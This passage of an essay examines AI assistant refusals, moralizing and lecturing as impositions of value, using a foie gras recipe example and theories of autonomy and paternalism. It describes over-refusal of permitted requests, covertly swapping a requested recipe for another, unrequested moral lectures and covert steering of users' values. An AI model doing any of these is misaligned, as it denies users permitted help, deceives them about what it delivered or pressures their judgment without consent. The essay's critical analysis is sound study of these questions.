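# Refusals, moralizing and lecturing by AI assistants as forms of value imposition

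## What refusing, moralizing and lecturing are

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Sometimes an assistant declines a request, sometimes it does the task but adds an unwanted comment about its morality, and sometimes it both declines and comments. Critics object to all three for much the same reason, which is that the company behind the assistant has put its own values in place of the user's. But declining and commenting are different acts, and they may not be equally bad. The question is which intrudes more on the user's autonomy, meaning a person's ability to run their own life by their own judgment, with real options to choose from.

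### One request, five answers

Suppose a home cook asks an assistant for a recipe for foie gras, the fattened liver of a duck or goose. Boursorama's *Le Brésil bannit la vente de foie gras* (2026) describes how producers force large quantities of food through a tube into the bird's throat, which makes the liver swell rapidly.

People disagree about whether this is acceptable. Brazil banned the production and sale of foie gras in July 2026, citing cruelty. Paraguassu and Griffin (2026), in *Brazil's Lula signs into law foie gras ban, angering France*, report that French diplomats had pressed for a veto and that France considers the dish part of its culinary heritage. A 2022 European Union report found that producers respected animal welfare rules, but Brazilian activists question that finding. In November 2026, 73% of voters in Washington, D.C. backed a foie gras ban, according to the provisional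 count in The Korea Times' *Voters in US capital say 'oui' to foie gras ban* (2026). Several European countries restrict force-feeding but allow shops to sell foie gras.

These laws deal with producers and sellers. Explaining how to cook a liver breaks none of them, so nobody can defend a refusal here as simple crime prevention. Here are five answers the cook might get, all invented:

- The plain recipe: "Cut the chilled foie gras into thick slices, score and salt them, and sear them in a very hot, dry pan for under a minute a side. Serve at once on toasted brioche."
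- The recipe with comment: the same instructions, and then, "Foie gras is cruel. Producers push a tube down a duck's throat and force in feed until its liver swells. No meal justifies that, and you should make a mushroom pâté instead."
- The bare refusal: "I can't help with that."
- The refusal with comment: "I can't help with that," and then the same paragraph about cruelty.
- The swapped recipe: "Here's your foie gras. Cook the livers gently in butter with shallots and a splash of cognac, blend until smooth, and chill overnight." The ingredients list calls for chicken livers, and nothing in the answer mentions the change.

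A refusal here means any response that does not deliver what the user asked for, whatever reason it gives. A bare refusal gives no reason. The swapped recipe is also a refusal, of a kind called covert dilution, which means delivering a weakened or altered version of the task without telling the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts silent reinterpretation of a request among the ways a model can fail to comply. Although an experienced cook would spot the chicken livers at once, someone who asked for a persuasive essay might never know that they got a deliberately feeble one.

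The five answers fill a grid with two dimensions, whether the assistant does the task and whether it adds moral commentary.

| | No moral commentary | Moral commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the foie gras recipe | Plain recipe | Recipe with comment |
| Does not deliver it | Bare refusal; swapped recipe | Refusal with comment |

Whether an assistant helps with a request and whether it comments on the morality of the request vary independently. A recipe can come with or without a paragraph about cruelty, and so can a refusal to give one. An assistant's moral view of an act also doesn't determine whether it will help with the act. Faunalytics' *Exploring AI Biases In Animal Welfare* describes an early case in which Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, called eating ducks unethical when asked about it but readily supplied duck recipes. Nautilus' *AI’s Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) found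 something similar two years later. Newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude had become more likely to mention animal welfare when asked to analyze an ethical problem, but models were still willing to give recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs.

The grid doesn't record whether an answer is honest, so the bare refusal and the swapped recipe share a cell. A third kind of answer, the safe completion, makes the difference between them clearer. In a safe completion, the assistant briefly says what it is leaving out and gives as much permissible help as it can. An assistant whose developer disallowed foie gras might answer, "I don't give foie gras recipes, but here is a chicken liver parfait with a similar texture." The swapped recipe also gives the cook chicken livers, but without the disclosure that lets the cook know to look elsewhere.

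An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that was in fact acceptable. People disagree about whether requests for foie gras recipes are acceptable, so calling any of these refusals an over-refusal means taking a side in that disagreement.

### What counts as moral commentary

Moralizing means passing an unrequested moral judgment on the user, the request or its subject, whether or not the assistant does the task. Lecturing means giving unrequested instruction, longer than a remark, on how the user should think or behave. "Enjoy, though it's a cruel business" is moralizing but is too short to be a lecture. Three paragraphs on saturated fat and sensible eating habits are a lecture but not moralizing, because the advice concerns only the user's own health. In the invented answers, the paragraph about cruelty is both, though on a small scale. Moral commentary is the general term for moralizing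 and for lecturing on moral matters.

People easily mistake factual warnings, among other things, for moral commentary. "Foie gras gives off a lot of fat, so watch for flare-ups" contains no moral judgment, and neither does "Shops in California can't sell this." But facts can also imply a judgment. A cook who asks about searing times and gets a neutral sentence about feeding tubes will probably take it as a reproach, and that reading is probably correct.

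Giving a reason for a refusal is different from moralizing or lecturing. Users who are refused have an obvious interest in knowing why, even if they don't ask. If a cook wants a foie gras recipe and the assistant replies, "I don't help with dishes that depend on force-feeding," the cook learns what the assistant won't do and can look in a cookbook instead. Adding "You shouldn't be eating it" explains nothing further about the refusal. The distinction can be hard to draw, though. "I won't help, because force-feeding is cruel" is both a reason and a moral judgment, and sensible people could classify it either way.

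An assistant is not moralizing when it gives an ethical view the user requested, however stern that view is. If a cook asks, "Is it wrong to eat foie gras?", the assistant can answer that it is without moralizing. Requested judgments can still do harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, describes conversations of about ten to more than 200 exchanges in which an assistant acted as a moral arbiter on matters such as spending, dating and careers. It told users what they "should" and "must" do, and did not refer them back to their own values. The users kept asking whether what they were doing was okay, and often adopted the assistant's verdicts as their own standards. This may damage a person's judgment more than an unrequested remark about the ethics of foie gras would, but it is a different problem from moralizing because these users wanted a verdict.

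### A test from linguistics

So far the definition of moralizing rests on a reader's sense of what a judgment is. Linguists have tried to pin it down further. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, collected some 11,500 short German passages, from sources such as parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and Wikipedia discussions, and had annotators mark the moralizing ones. They required three things of a moralizing speech act:

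1. It invokes a moral value, such as fairness or the avoidance of harm.
2. It makes a demand, explicit or implicit, that someone act, refrain from acting or adopt a stance.
3. It links the two argumentatively, so that the value supports the demand.

The paragraph about cruelty meets all the criteria for moralizing language. It mentions the harm to the duck, it includes a demand for a mushroom pâté instead, and it connects the two with "no meal justifies that". It meets them whether it follows a recipe or a refusal, which is further evidence that commentary and refusal are separate. The plain recipe and the bare refusal meet none of the criteria. Neither does the swapped recipe, so a search for moralizing language would miss it, even though the designers' values have plainly changed what the cook gets to eat.

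"Enjoy, though it's a cruel business" is harder to classify because it expresses a value but makes no explicit demand. Becker and colleagues handle such cases by restating the implied demand as a simple sentence, so "Women still earn less than men" becomes "Women should be paid equally." By that method, the remark becomes something like "You should not eat this," and it passes. Almost half of the demands in their corpus were implicit.

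The criteria differ slightly from the definition of moralizing given above. They require a demand, while the definition requires only a judgment. They also apply whether or not anyone asked for the speaker's view, which matters little in a parliamentary debate but a great deal in a conversation with an assistant. For example, "No, you shouldn't eat it, because it's cruel" meets all three criteria even when the user asked for that judgment.

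Becker and colleagues also stress that moral words alone do not make a passage moralizing. A statement that researchers gathered data on child poverty counts as neutral. By the same reasoning, so would a sentence in a recipe's introduction noting that activists call force-feeding torture and that Washington voted for a ban. Language models are bad at this distinction. When Becker and colleagues had several models sort the passages, a common error was to flag neutral uses of words like "duty" and "responsibility," even inside quotations.

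People also disagree about what counts as moralizing. Following the same detailed instructions on a sample of 150 passages, student assistants labelled 23–24% as moralizing, the project's experts averaged 38%, and the models labelled 59%. The experts had worked with the definition for a year or more, and Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday notion of moralizing is narrower than theirs. These were German texts by human writers, and an assistant's "you should" may be easier to spot than an editorialist's irony. Still, a figure for how often an assistant moralizes is hard to interpret without knowing who or what labelled the answers.

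Becker and colleagues expressly decline to rate moralizing as good or bad, but philosophers have a neighboring word, moralism, for something already at fault. Julia Driver, in *Moralism* (2005), defines it as the illicit use of moral considerations, and the German handbook entry *Moralismus* (2023) quotes her view that the fault can lie in "the excessive imposition of values." Vaccarezza and Zuolo, in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2025), trace moralism to two sources. The person judging may weigh moral reasons badly against other reasons, or may fail to respect the other person's moral authority and claim a role that nobody gave them. One of their examples is a complete stranger who learns about your private life and emails you about your failings as a spouse. The stranger could be right about the marriage and still lack the standing to write. In the same way, a cook might agree with every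 word about the ducks and still resent hearing it from software. Better moral reasoning by the assistant would not answer that complaint, because the complaint is about standing.

### Influence and imposition

An assistant's manner has several sources. Developers first train a language model to predict text across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and the model picks up assumptions from that writing as well as grammar. Next, people or other AI models rate candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. Often the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers and uses its scores to train the assistant. Written guidelines shape what the raters, human or AI, treat as a good answer. Finally, a business that builds a product on the assistant can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that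 the model receives before the user's message.

Values enter at each of these points. If raters prefer the recipe with a comment to the plain recipe, the next version of the assistant will comment a little more. Guidelines can be very general. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written specifications of their behavior, includes the rule "The assistant should choose responses that are more ethical and moral." A vegan and a French chef could both accept that rule and still disagree about which of the five answers it favors.

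Value influence is any effect of the designers' values on what the user reads or can do. Every trained assistant has some. A developer who told raters to reward only obedience would still be building in a value, that the customer decides. Giving a recipe without ethical comment is not neutral either. The Nautilus article argues that uncritical compliance is a moral problem because assistants that ignore the ethics of food will reinforce the consumption of factory-farmed animals. Yet it concedes that a household robot that always cooked vegan meals for a family of meat-eaters would interfere with their autonomy. Refusals can also have effects beyond the single user. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal on certain topics as reflecting company policy and subtly shaping public discourse.

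Every answer reflects somebody's values, but a refusal or a lecture can still be more of an imposition than a plain recipe. A librarian who chooses which books to buy influences every reader in town, but one who hides a book when a reader asks for it, or voices disapproval as the reader reads it, also interferes with that reader's own choice.

Value imposition is value influence that closes the user's options or puts pressure on the user's judgment without consent. Refusing to give a recipe, without comment, closes an option, though a minor one because many cookbooks contain the recipe. Giving the recipe with a comment leaves the option open but puts pressure on the cook's judgment. Refusing with a comment closes the option and adds the pressure. Swapping in a different recipe closes the option and conceals this from the cook. Giving the recipe without comment does none of these things, though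 it may influence demand for duck liver.

A chatbot can put pressure on someone's judgment without sounding preachy. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had instructions to stay respectful, neutral and calm, to restate the user's reasons before adding a new perspective, and never to state which way it was guiding the user. Little of this would sound like a lecture. But people cannot consent to being guided if they do not know it is happening, so this counts as imposition, while a blunt "foie gras is cruel" in reply to a direct question does not.

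An imposition is wrongful when nothing justifies it. One common objection is that it is paternalistic, which means it replaces another person's judgment with one's own on a matter that is theirs to decide. An assistant that withheld the recipe to protect the cook's health would be paternalistic. Withholding it for the sake of the ducks is harder to classify, because Brazil's legislators and France's producers disagree about whether the treatment of the ducks is for the diner to decide.

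## Which intrudes more, according to theories of autonomy

Most philosophers who write about autonomy have governments, doctors or interfering relatives in mind, and they disagree about what makes interference objectionable. Some look at what a person can still do afterwards, and others at what the interference implies about the person's ability to think. The choice of theory therefore affects whether refusing or moralizing looks worse. An assistant that refuses to help a cook prepare foie gras denies the cook something, while one that helps but adds a paragraph about cruelty denies the cook nothing and may still be insulting.

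### Autonomy as having enough options

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, gave the best-known account of autonomy in terms of options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought of autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. Autonomy, in his account, requires the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation.

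Two of Raz's invented characters illustrate what "adequate" means. The Man in the Pit is trapped in a hole with enough food to survive. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing larger. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. All her decisions are momentous, since a wrong one could kill her, and she never gets to think about anything else. Neither is autonomous, because autonomy requires both large and small choices, including some that have nothing to do with staying alive.

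Raz also distinguishes coercion, which reduces a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves the options alone and distorts the way the person chooses.

By this standard, refusal is worse than commentary, because only refusal removes an option. The comment would threaten the cook's independence only if it were manipulative, for instance if it invented a health scare, and the paragraph about feeding tubes is a blunt opinion based on a fact. Adding that paragraph to a refusal doesn't remove any further options, so the two open refusals are equally intrusive. Swapping the recipe is the most intrusive, because it deceives the cook as well as removing the option.

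A refusal can make someone's options worse without making them seriously bad. Raz's adequate range of options is a threshold, and a home cook who can't get one recipe from one program is still far above it. Raz was mostly concerned with choices that shape a life, such as careers and marriages, but some requests to assistants come much closer to those. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested models on requests for help evading rules that hardly anyone would defend, including requests from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship and a person facing a housing policy that discriminates by family status. Refusing these requests could affect what the journalist can publish and where the other person can live.

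Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, so a person who loses a bad option loses nothing that matters. On this view, the refusal does a little damage to the cook's autonomy unless foie gras is indefensibly cruel, in which case it does none. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects Raz's claim as too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, also disagrees, arguing that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects to have an adequate range. This is plausible, since a person can choose to give up foie gras on principle only if they could have had it. If Wall is right, the cook can complain about the refusal even if foie gras is indefensibly cruel.

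### Can the user just switch?

A developer can reply that anyone who dislikes a refusal is free to try another assistant. This is a serious defence if autonomy depends on the options a person has, because what matters then is whether the user can get the recipe from any source.

Assistants differ in what they refuse. Pan and Xu found substantially higher refusal rates in models from China than in models from elsewhere, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Pattison and colleagues print two models' answers to the same request from the censored journalist, and one gives usable advice while the other declines.

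Still, the alternative has to be a real substitute, which is easier to find for a recipe than for a companion. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese users of companion chatbots during a change in national AI regulation, describes an online argument about this. One post cited the services still available elsewhere as evidence that a withdrawal was unnecessary. A reply questioned whether those services were comparable in the ways that mattered.

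Switching also fails if every assistant refuses the same things. Raz remarked that a choice among hundreds of identical houses is no choice at all, compared with one between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Pattison and colleagues tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, all current in spring 2026, and kept only cases in which a moderate, impartial observer should see the injustice at once. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, ten commercial models refused on average 14% of requests for material criticizing governments in permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. (The Board is the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

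Averages like these don't show how often a user can't get help from any assistant. Suppose three assistants each refuse 75% of some class of requests. If their refusals are unrelated, all three will refuse the same request about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so a user who tries all three will get help more often than not. If they refuse the same requests, the figure is 75% and switching doesn't help. With a refusal rate of 34%, all three will refuse about 4% of the time if their refusals are unrelated and 34% if they are the same. The overlap between models can therefore matter as much as how often each one refuses. Some overlap is likely, because developers use similar training methods on similar text.

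*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions the fear that using a single algorithm for all hiring or lending decisions would make it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. It also argues that considerations of agency point both ways, since a single algorithm can make it harder for people to work towards a better outcome but can also be too easy to game. The second point applies to assistants too, since a phrasing that gets past one refusal might get past them all. I am less confident that the first does, because recipes aren't scarce in the way jobs are. When one applicant misses out on a job, another gets it, but when every assistant refuses to give a recipe, nobody gets it.

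Critics who call assistants gatekeepers usually mean this kind of power. Dai and colleagues describe refusals as gatekeepers for ethical or "safe" interaction. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, argues that refusal is a site of power shaped by institutional risk management and opaque decisions, not a neutral safeguard. The criticism is strongest where one provider dominates. A pupil whose school licenses a single assistant can't switch, and neither can an employee whose firm blocks the others, whereas the home cook can use another assistant or a cookbook.

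### Paternalism as substituted judgment

Counting options leaves out the reason for closing one. A cook might shrug at a missing recipe and still resent the thought behind it, if the thought is that cooks can't be trusted with butter and liver. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something when:

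1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin admits that the interference condition is tricky. For example, it is unclear whether a wife limits her husband's liberty if she hides her own sleeping pills from him because he may be suicidal. It is also unclear whether an assistant limits a cook's liberty by withholding a recipe, since the cook had no particular right to its help.

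Under the condition about motive, identically worded refusals can differ in whether they are paternalistic. An assistant might answer "I can't help with that" because its developer thinks rich food is bad for people, and that would be paternalistic. If the developer wants to spare the ducks, the refusal implies nothing about the cook's judgment. If the developer fears bad publicity, the refusal has nothing to do with the cook's welfare. When the assistant gives no reason, the cook has to guess which motive applies.

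A moral motive can also be paternalistic. A developer might refuse because it thinks cooking foie gras would worsen the cook's character, which Dworkin would class as moral paternalism. He distinguishes this from legal moralism, the idea that the law may prohibit conduct simply because it is wrong, whatever its effect on the person. A developer that refuses only because it thinks foie gras is wrong is closer to the legal moralist.

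Seana Shiffrin's account, from a 2000 article on unconscionable contracts, is broader than Dworkin's. For Shiffrin, paternalism means substituting your judgment for another person's, about their interests or anything else that is legitimately theirs to control, because you think yours is better. You needn't be trying to benefit them. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) quotes her example of a man who is asking a question at a talk when an excited colleague interrupts with "Isn't this a better way to put the point?" and takes over. The colleague wants a better question and may have no interest in the man's welfare, but she has still substituted her judgment for his.

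On this definition, even a refusal for the ducks' sake would be paternalistic if dinner is the cook's to decide and the developer refuses because it thinks the cook has reasoned badly about it. But the developer can refuse without judging the cook's reasoning. Shiffrin's article defends courts that decline to enforce grossly one-sided contracts. Such a court may have no opinion about whether the weaker party was foolish to sign, and may just not want to assist in exploitation. A developer can decline to assist in force-feeding on similar grounds of conscience.

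Shiffrin also gives a reason to prefer arguing with someone to refusing them without explanation. Suppose A won't help B with a carpentry project because A thinks B depends too much on other people. If A explains this and persuades B to work alone, Shiffrin thinks neither the persuasion nor A's decision not to help is paternalistic. But she thinks it would be paternalistic for A "just to refuse baldly" for the same reason. Galley explains the difference by distinguishing distrust of a person's will from distrust of their judgment. Someone who argues with you may doubt that you will look after yourself unprompted, but expects you to recognize a good reason.

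Galley goes further and argues that withholding reasons can itself be paternalistic. In his example, a professor called David meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who rejects all vaccines, at a diner. David has a lecture on vaccine misinformation ready, but says nothing because he decides she is incapable of following the argument. Galley thinks this wrongs Rebecca, though it would have been fine for David to keep quiet because he was tired or wanted to drink his coffee. Similarly, a developer that trains an assistant to refuse without explanation treats users as David treats Rebecca if it does so because it thinks they couldn't understand the reasons, but not if it does so to keep answers short.

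So a bare refusal for the cook's own good counts as worse than the recipe with comment, which lets the cook weigh the objection and carry on. A swapped recipe meant to protect the cook is worse still. It resembles a case in Tsai, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, in which one spouse replaces the cardigan in the other's suitcase with a blazer for a job interview, just before the other leaves for the airport. Tsai thinks the shared history and trust of a marriage can make such interference acceptable. An assistant has no such relationship with the cook.

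### When reasons are unwelcome

*Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (Tsai, 2014) argues that offering people reasons can be paternalistic. Tsai counts it as paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on the person's own deliberation. The paragraph about cruelty may therefore not be harmless, even if offering reasons seems to respect the user's judgment.

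In Tsai's main example, Claire has just got into several law schools and philosophy PhD programs and has a month to choose. That same evening her father, Peter, presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials to steer her towards law. Peter thinks Claire will decide badly on her own, and nothing she says could change his mind. The figures may all be accurate, but Tsai objects that Peter has intervened before Claire could work through the reasons for herself, so the decision will be less fully hers.

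The recipe with comment only partly matches this. The comment may well convey distrust, because the assistant presumes that someone who wants foie gras hasn't thought about how producers make it. But it intrudes less, because Claire was still deciding, whereas the cook has apparently decided and gets the recipe anyway. The refusal with comment is harder to dismiss, since the assistant has backed its opinion by withholding the recipe. The bare refusal offers no reasons, so Tsai's argument doesn't apply to it.

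It is also unclear whether anyone distrusts this cook in particular, since a developer that trains an assistant to comment on foie gras is applying a policy to everybody. Tsai argues in a later chapter that people mainly resent paternalistic institutions for limiting their choices, and paternalistic individuals for insulting them. Hearing an official announce that Americans need to save more money is different from hearing your in-laws say that you do. An assistant falls somewhere between the two, because its policy covers millions of people, but the cook reads "you should make a mushroom pâté" as an answer to a question they just asked.

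An obvious reply to Tsai is that giving reasons leaves the choice with the user, who can ignore the comment and cook the dish anyway. Galley develops a version of this reply, arguing that Tsai's conditions come in degrees. He thinks Peter's conduct is objectionable because of how much evidence he presents, when he presents it, his air of authority and his refusal to listen. On Galley's view, a father who mentioned one article that Claire might have missed, and then heard her out, would do nothing wrong. By that standard, a single informative sentence about force-feeding is fine, while "No meal justifies that" has something of Peter's tone. The cook can argue back, and the assistant may concede the point, but that is unlikely to change what it tells the next cook.

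The reply also assumes that people weigh what an assistant tells them. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* simply answered "you're right" and "I'll do it." Those users had asked for a verdict, however, so experiments can measure the effects of unrequested remarks more directly.

Other philosophers accept that persuasion can be disrespectful but explain it differently. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This simplifies the foie gras case, because a cook who wrote "just the recipe, please" has a clear complaint, while one who doesn't mind the comment has little to complain about. Bondy (2024) holds that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of their understanding. That describes Peter better than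 it describes the assistant, since the cook wasn't inquiring into the ethics of foie gras.

Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* focuses on beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons, such as loyalty to a group, and also see as evidence of their good sense. Marshall thinks a persuader can handle the personal reasons in three ways, each presumptively disrespectful. Ignoring them is insensitive, raising them openly is uncivil, and working on them covertly is manipulative. If a cook's family has made foie gras for generations, an assistant that adds the paragraph about cruelty ignores the cook's personal reasons for defending the dish. Saying "You only defend it because your grandmother made it" would be ruder, and quietly playing on the cook's affection for animals would be worse in another way, because it is manipulative. Marshall doesn't conclude that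 people should stop persuading each other, and he suggests that fully informed consent can remove the disrespect.

### Moralism and the standing to blame

An assistant's comment could be out of place even if it expressed no doubt about the cook's intelligence. Julia Driver's *Moralism* divides the illicit use of moral considerations into absolutism, excessive standards, and presenting non-moral considerations as moral. "No meal justifies that" is at least absolute in form. Treating an occasional luxury as a serious failing might set the standard too high, and scolding the cook about cholesterol as if it were a sin would turn a health matter into a moral one. C. A. J. Coady, who edited the collection *What's Wrong with Moralism?* (2006), also distinguishes kinds of moralism, including seeing moral issues where there are none and imposing moral judgments on people inappropriately.

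An assistant with better moral judgment could avoid absolutism and excessive standards. But Craig Taylor argues in his book *Moralism* (2012) that even a true moral judgment can be unreasonable if it is uncalled for in the circumstances.

One explanation is that the speaker lacks standing, meaning the right to blame this person for this thing. Taylor discusses Robert Fullinwider's view that moralists judge others without the right to do so, which comes from a personal relationship or a social role. Spouses can judge some of each other's conduct, and doctors can judge other doctors' professional conduct. On this view, an assistant has a weak claim to standing, because it isn't the cook's friend and its role is to help with tasks, which doesn't obviously include supervising the person who sets them.

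Taylor thinks Fullinwider's view is incomplete, because anyone may speak about grave public wrongs, and people can be guilty of moralism even when they have the right to speak. An assistant's defenders could argue that force-feeding is a grave public wrong. That would at most entitle the assistant to criticize the practice. It would not make every person who asks for a recipe an appropriate target for that criticism.

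Blame from an assistant is odd for other reasons too. People commonly lose standing to blame others through hypocrisy or complicity. An assistant can hardly be a hypocrite about food, since it doesn't eat, but in the recipe with comment it is complicit, because it condemns a dish it has just explained how to cook. The refusal with comment is at least consistent. It is also uncertain whether an assistant can blame anyone, or whether the blame comes from the company that trained it. If it comes from the company, the cook is being criticized by strangers who won't hear a reply.

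Those strangers also know nothing about the case. *Moralism and morally accountable beings* describes the most extreme moralism as an inability to see those one judges as real, morally accountable people. An assistant that attaches the same paragraph to every request for foie gras makes a similar mistake. The person asking might be a novelist checking a detail, or might have a liver from a farm that doesn't force-feed its birds.

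Misplaced criticism does harm beyond the insult. *The problem with moralism* argues that unwarranted moral criticism weakens the force of legitimate moral criticism. For example, a user who has learned to skip the paragraph about ducks may also skip an important warning.

On this account, both answers with comments are worse than the bare refusal, which passes no explicit judgment. But real refusals can imply one, for example by following an apology with a hint that the request was improper. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, examined how chatbots regulate moral values when they decline "unsafe" requests, and found that their refusals tend to raise the stakes despite their apologetic openings.

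### Comparing the answers

| Answer | Options | Substituted judgment | Unrequested reasons | Moralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe | No loss | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Recipe with comment | No loss | Little objection; the cook still decides | Disrespectful if it conveys distrust and intrudes | Bad if uncalled for, excessive or without standing |
| Bare refusal | Closes an option; a small loss if others supply it | Paternalistic if it is for the cook's own good; need not be if it is for the ducks | No objection | No explicit judgment |
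| Refusal with comment | Same loss as the bare refusal | Same as the bare refusal, but better if the comment gives real reasons | Like the recipe with comment, and harder to brush off | Like the recipe with comment, though more consistent |
| Swapped recipe | Worst; closes an option and deceives | Worst if it is for the cook's own good | Not covered; offers no reasons | Not covered; passes no open judgment |

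Whether refusing or commenting is more intrusive depends on what autonomy means. If it means having options, the bare refusal is worse than the recipe with a comment, though the difference shrinks as the cook has more alternatives. If it means having other people respect your judgment, the comment can be worse, particularly when the refusal is meant to protect the ducks and implies nothing about the cook. But when the developer refuses in order to protect cooks from their own choices, Shiffrin's argument implies that open disagreement is more respectful.

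Moralizing doesn't make a refusal less intrusive on any of these accounts, unless it gives the cook reasons they can use. Otherwise, the cook still lacks the recipe and is also criticized. A cook who learns that the assistant objects to force-feeding can dispute the policy or ask about liver from a bird that wasn't force-fed.

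## When a refusal or a moral comment is justified

Limiting someone's options or putting pressure on their judgment isn't always wrong. An assistant that refuses to write phishing emails obstructs the user's plans, but hardly anyone would object. It is harder to say what justifies that refusal, and whether the same justification covers refusing the foie gras recipe.

### Harm to other people

The most familiar defence of a refusal is that the task would hurt somebody else. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, use this idea to work out when people should be able to override a machine that refuses an order. They think the person giving the order should be able to override the refusal if the order endangers only that person, but not if it endangers others, such as workers standing near an industrial robot, because the workers can't consent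 to the risk.

Slavkovik and colleagues would let the user override objections that a task is unethical, antisocial or illegal. They see machines primarily as tools that extend a person's will, so a user may knowingly order one to break a norm if they accept liability. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because it would be immoral. They class the refusal as conscientious objection, which would let the user override it, even though phishing has victims who haven't consented. It makes more sense to treat this as a case of harm to others.

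Accepting liability also means little in a chat, because anyone can type "I take full responsibility" and the developer usually can't check who they are or hold them to it. A developer therefore has some reason to be stricter about illegal requests than Slavkovik and colleagues are.

The ducks can't consent either. If they count as third parties, the harm defence applies to foie gras, but weakly, because the bird is already dead and one more recipe adds very little to the demand for force-feeding. A phishing email, by contrast, causes harm directly.

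### Complicity

A developer might accept that providing a foie gras recipe does almost no harm and still not want to be involved. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) uses the legal idea of complicity, which means taking part in an illegal act by aiding or facilitating it, to describe models that help with unlawful requests. Cooking foie gras is legal in most places, so any complicity in providing the recipe would be moral rather than legal.

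Doctors have argued for decades about how far moral complicity extends. Wicclair, in *Conscientious Objection in Medicine*, describes doctors who won't perform abortions or say who will. Michael Bayles argued that they are consistent, because a doctor who thinks an abortion is wrong and sends the patient to a willing colleague helps both of them do wrong. Frank Chervenak and Laurence McCullough reply that a doctor who only hands over names and contact details isn't complicit, because the patient decides what happens next. Karen Brauer, a past president of Pharmacists for Life, compares giving out those details to refusing to kill a woman's husband but telling her about a friend who would.

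Daniel Sulmasy holds that a helper who shares the wrongdoer's purpose is simply complicit. Otherwise, he treats complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how necessary the help is, how close it is to the act, whether the helper is under duress, whether helping will become a habit, whether onlookers will take it for approval, whether it violates a special role, and whether there is a good enough reason for it.

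The answers to most of these questions favor giving the cook the recipe. The cook can easily find another, the force-feeding happened earlier and on a farm, and respect for the cook's choice is a decent reason to help. But nobody is forcing the developer to help, and the help is habitual because an assistant that gives the recipe once will give it to everyone who asks. A plain recipe might also look like approval. A comment would prevent that, so a developer worried about complicity has a reason to include one.

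Savulescu and Schuklenk (2016), in *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying*, would reject the idea that help matters less when others would supply it anyway. They argue that a member of a ten-man firing squad who believes the prisoner is innocent should put down his rifle, even though the other nine will kill the prisoner regardless. By that reasoning, an AI assistant that provides a meat recipe is not excused by the fact that cookbooks contain similar ones. The comparison is strained, though, because the squad's bullets cause the prisoner's death, whereas the animal is already dead when the assistant provides the recipe.

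Complicity also justifies only certain kinds of refusal. Wicclair distinguishes conscientious objection, which aims to avoid the objector's own complicity, from obstruction, which aims to stop other people from doing something. A developer that wants to avoid complicity can decline openly. Secretly swapping in chicken livers goes further, because it stops the cook from looking for the recipe elsewhere.

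### What doctors may refuse, and what they may say

Conscientious objection in medicine means refusing, on moral grounds, to provide a service that is legal and accepted by the profession. It is a useful comparison because regulators have had to set rules for both the refusal and what the doctor says while refusing.

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the UK. Under the GMC's *Personal beliefs and medical practice*, doctors may opt out of a procedure but may not turn away particular kinds of patient because of their beliefs about them. A doctor can decline to provide contraception to anyone, for example, but can't prescribe it only to married women. Doctors must do their best to let patients know about an objection in advance, for instance in the practice's printed material. If a patient could benefit from the treatment, the doctor must:

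- say that they don't provide it;
- tell the patient that they have a right to discuss all the options, including this one, with a practitioner who doesn't share the objection;
- make sure the patient has enough information to arrange that.

If the patient can't practically make the arrangements, the doctor must ensure that someone does so without delay. Doctors can't refuse to provide life-saving treatment in an emergency because of their beliefs, and they must never leave patients "with nowhere to turn."

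The rules on speech are stricter. Doctors may mention the reason for their objection but must take care "not to imply any judgement of the patient." They may discuss their own beliefs only if the patient asks directly or shows that they would welcome it. The GMC's *Religious and personal beliefs*, written for medical schools, states more bluntly that doctors who opt out must not "express disapproval of the patient's lifestyle, choices or beliefs."

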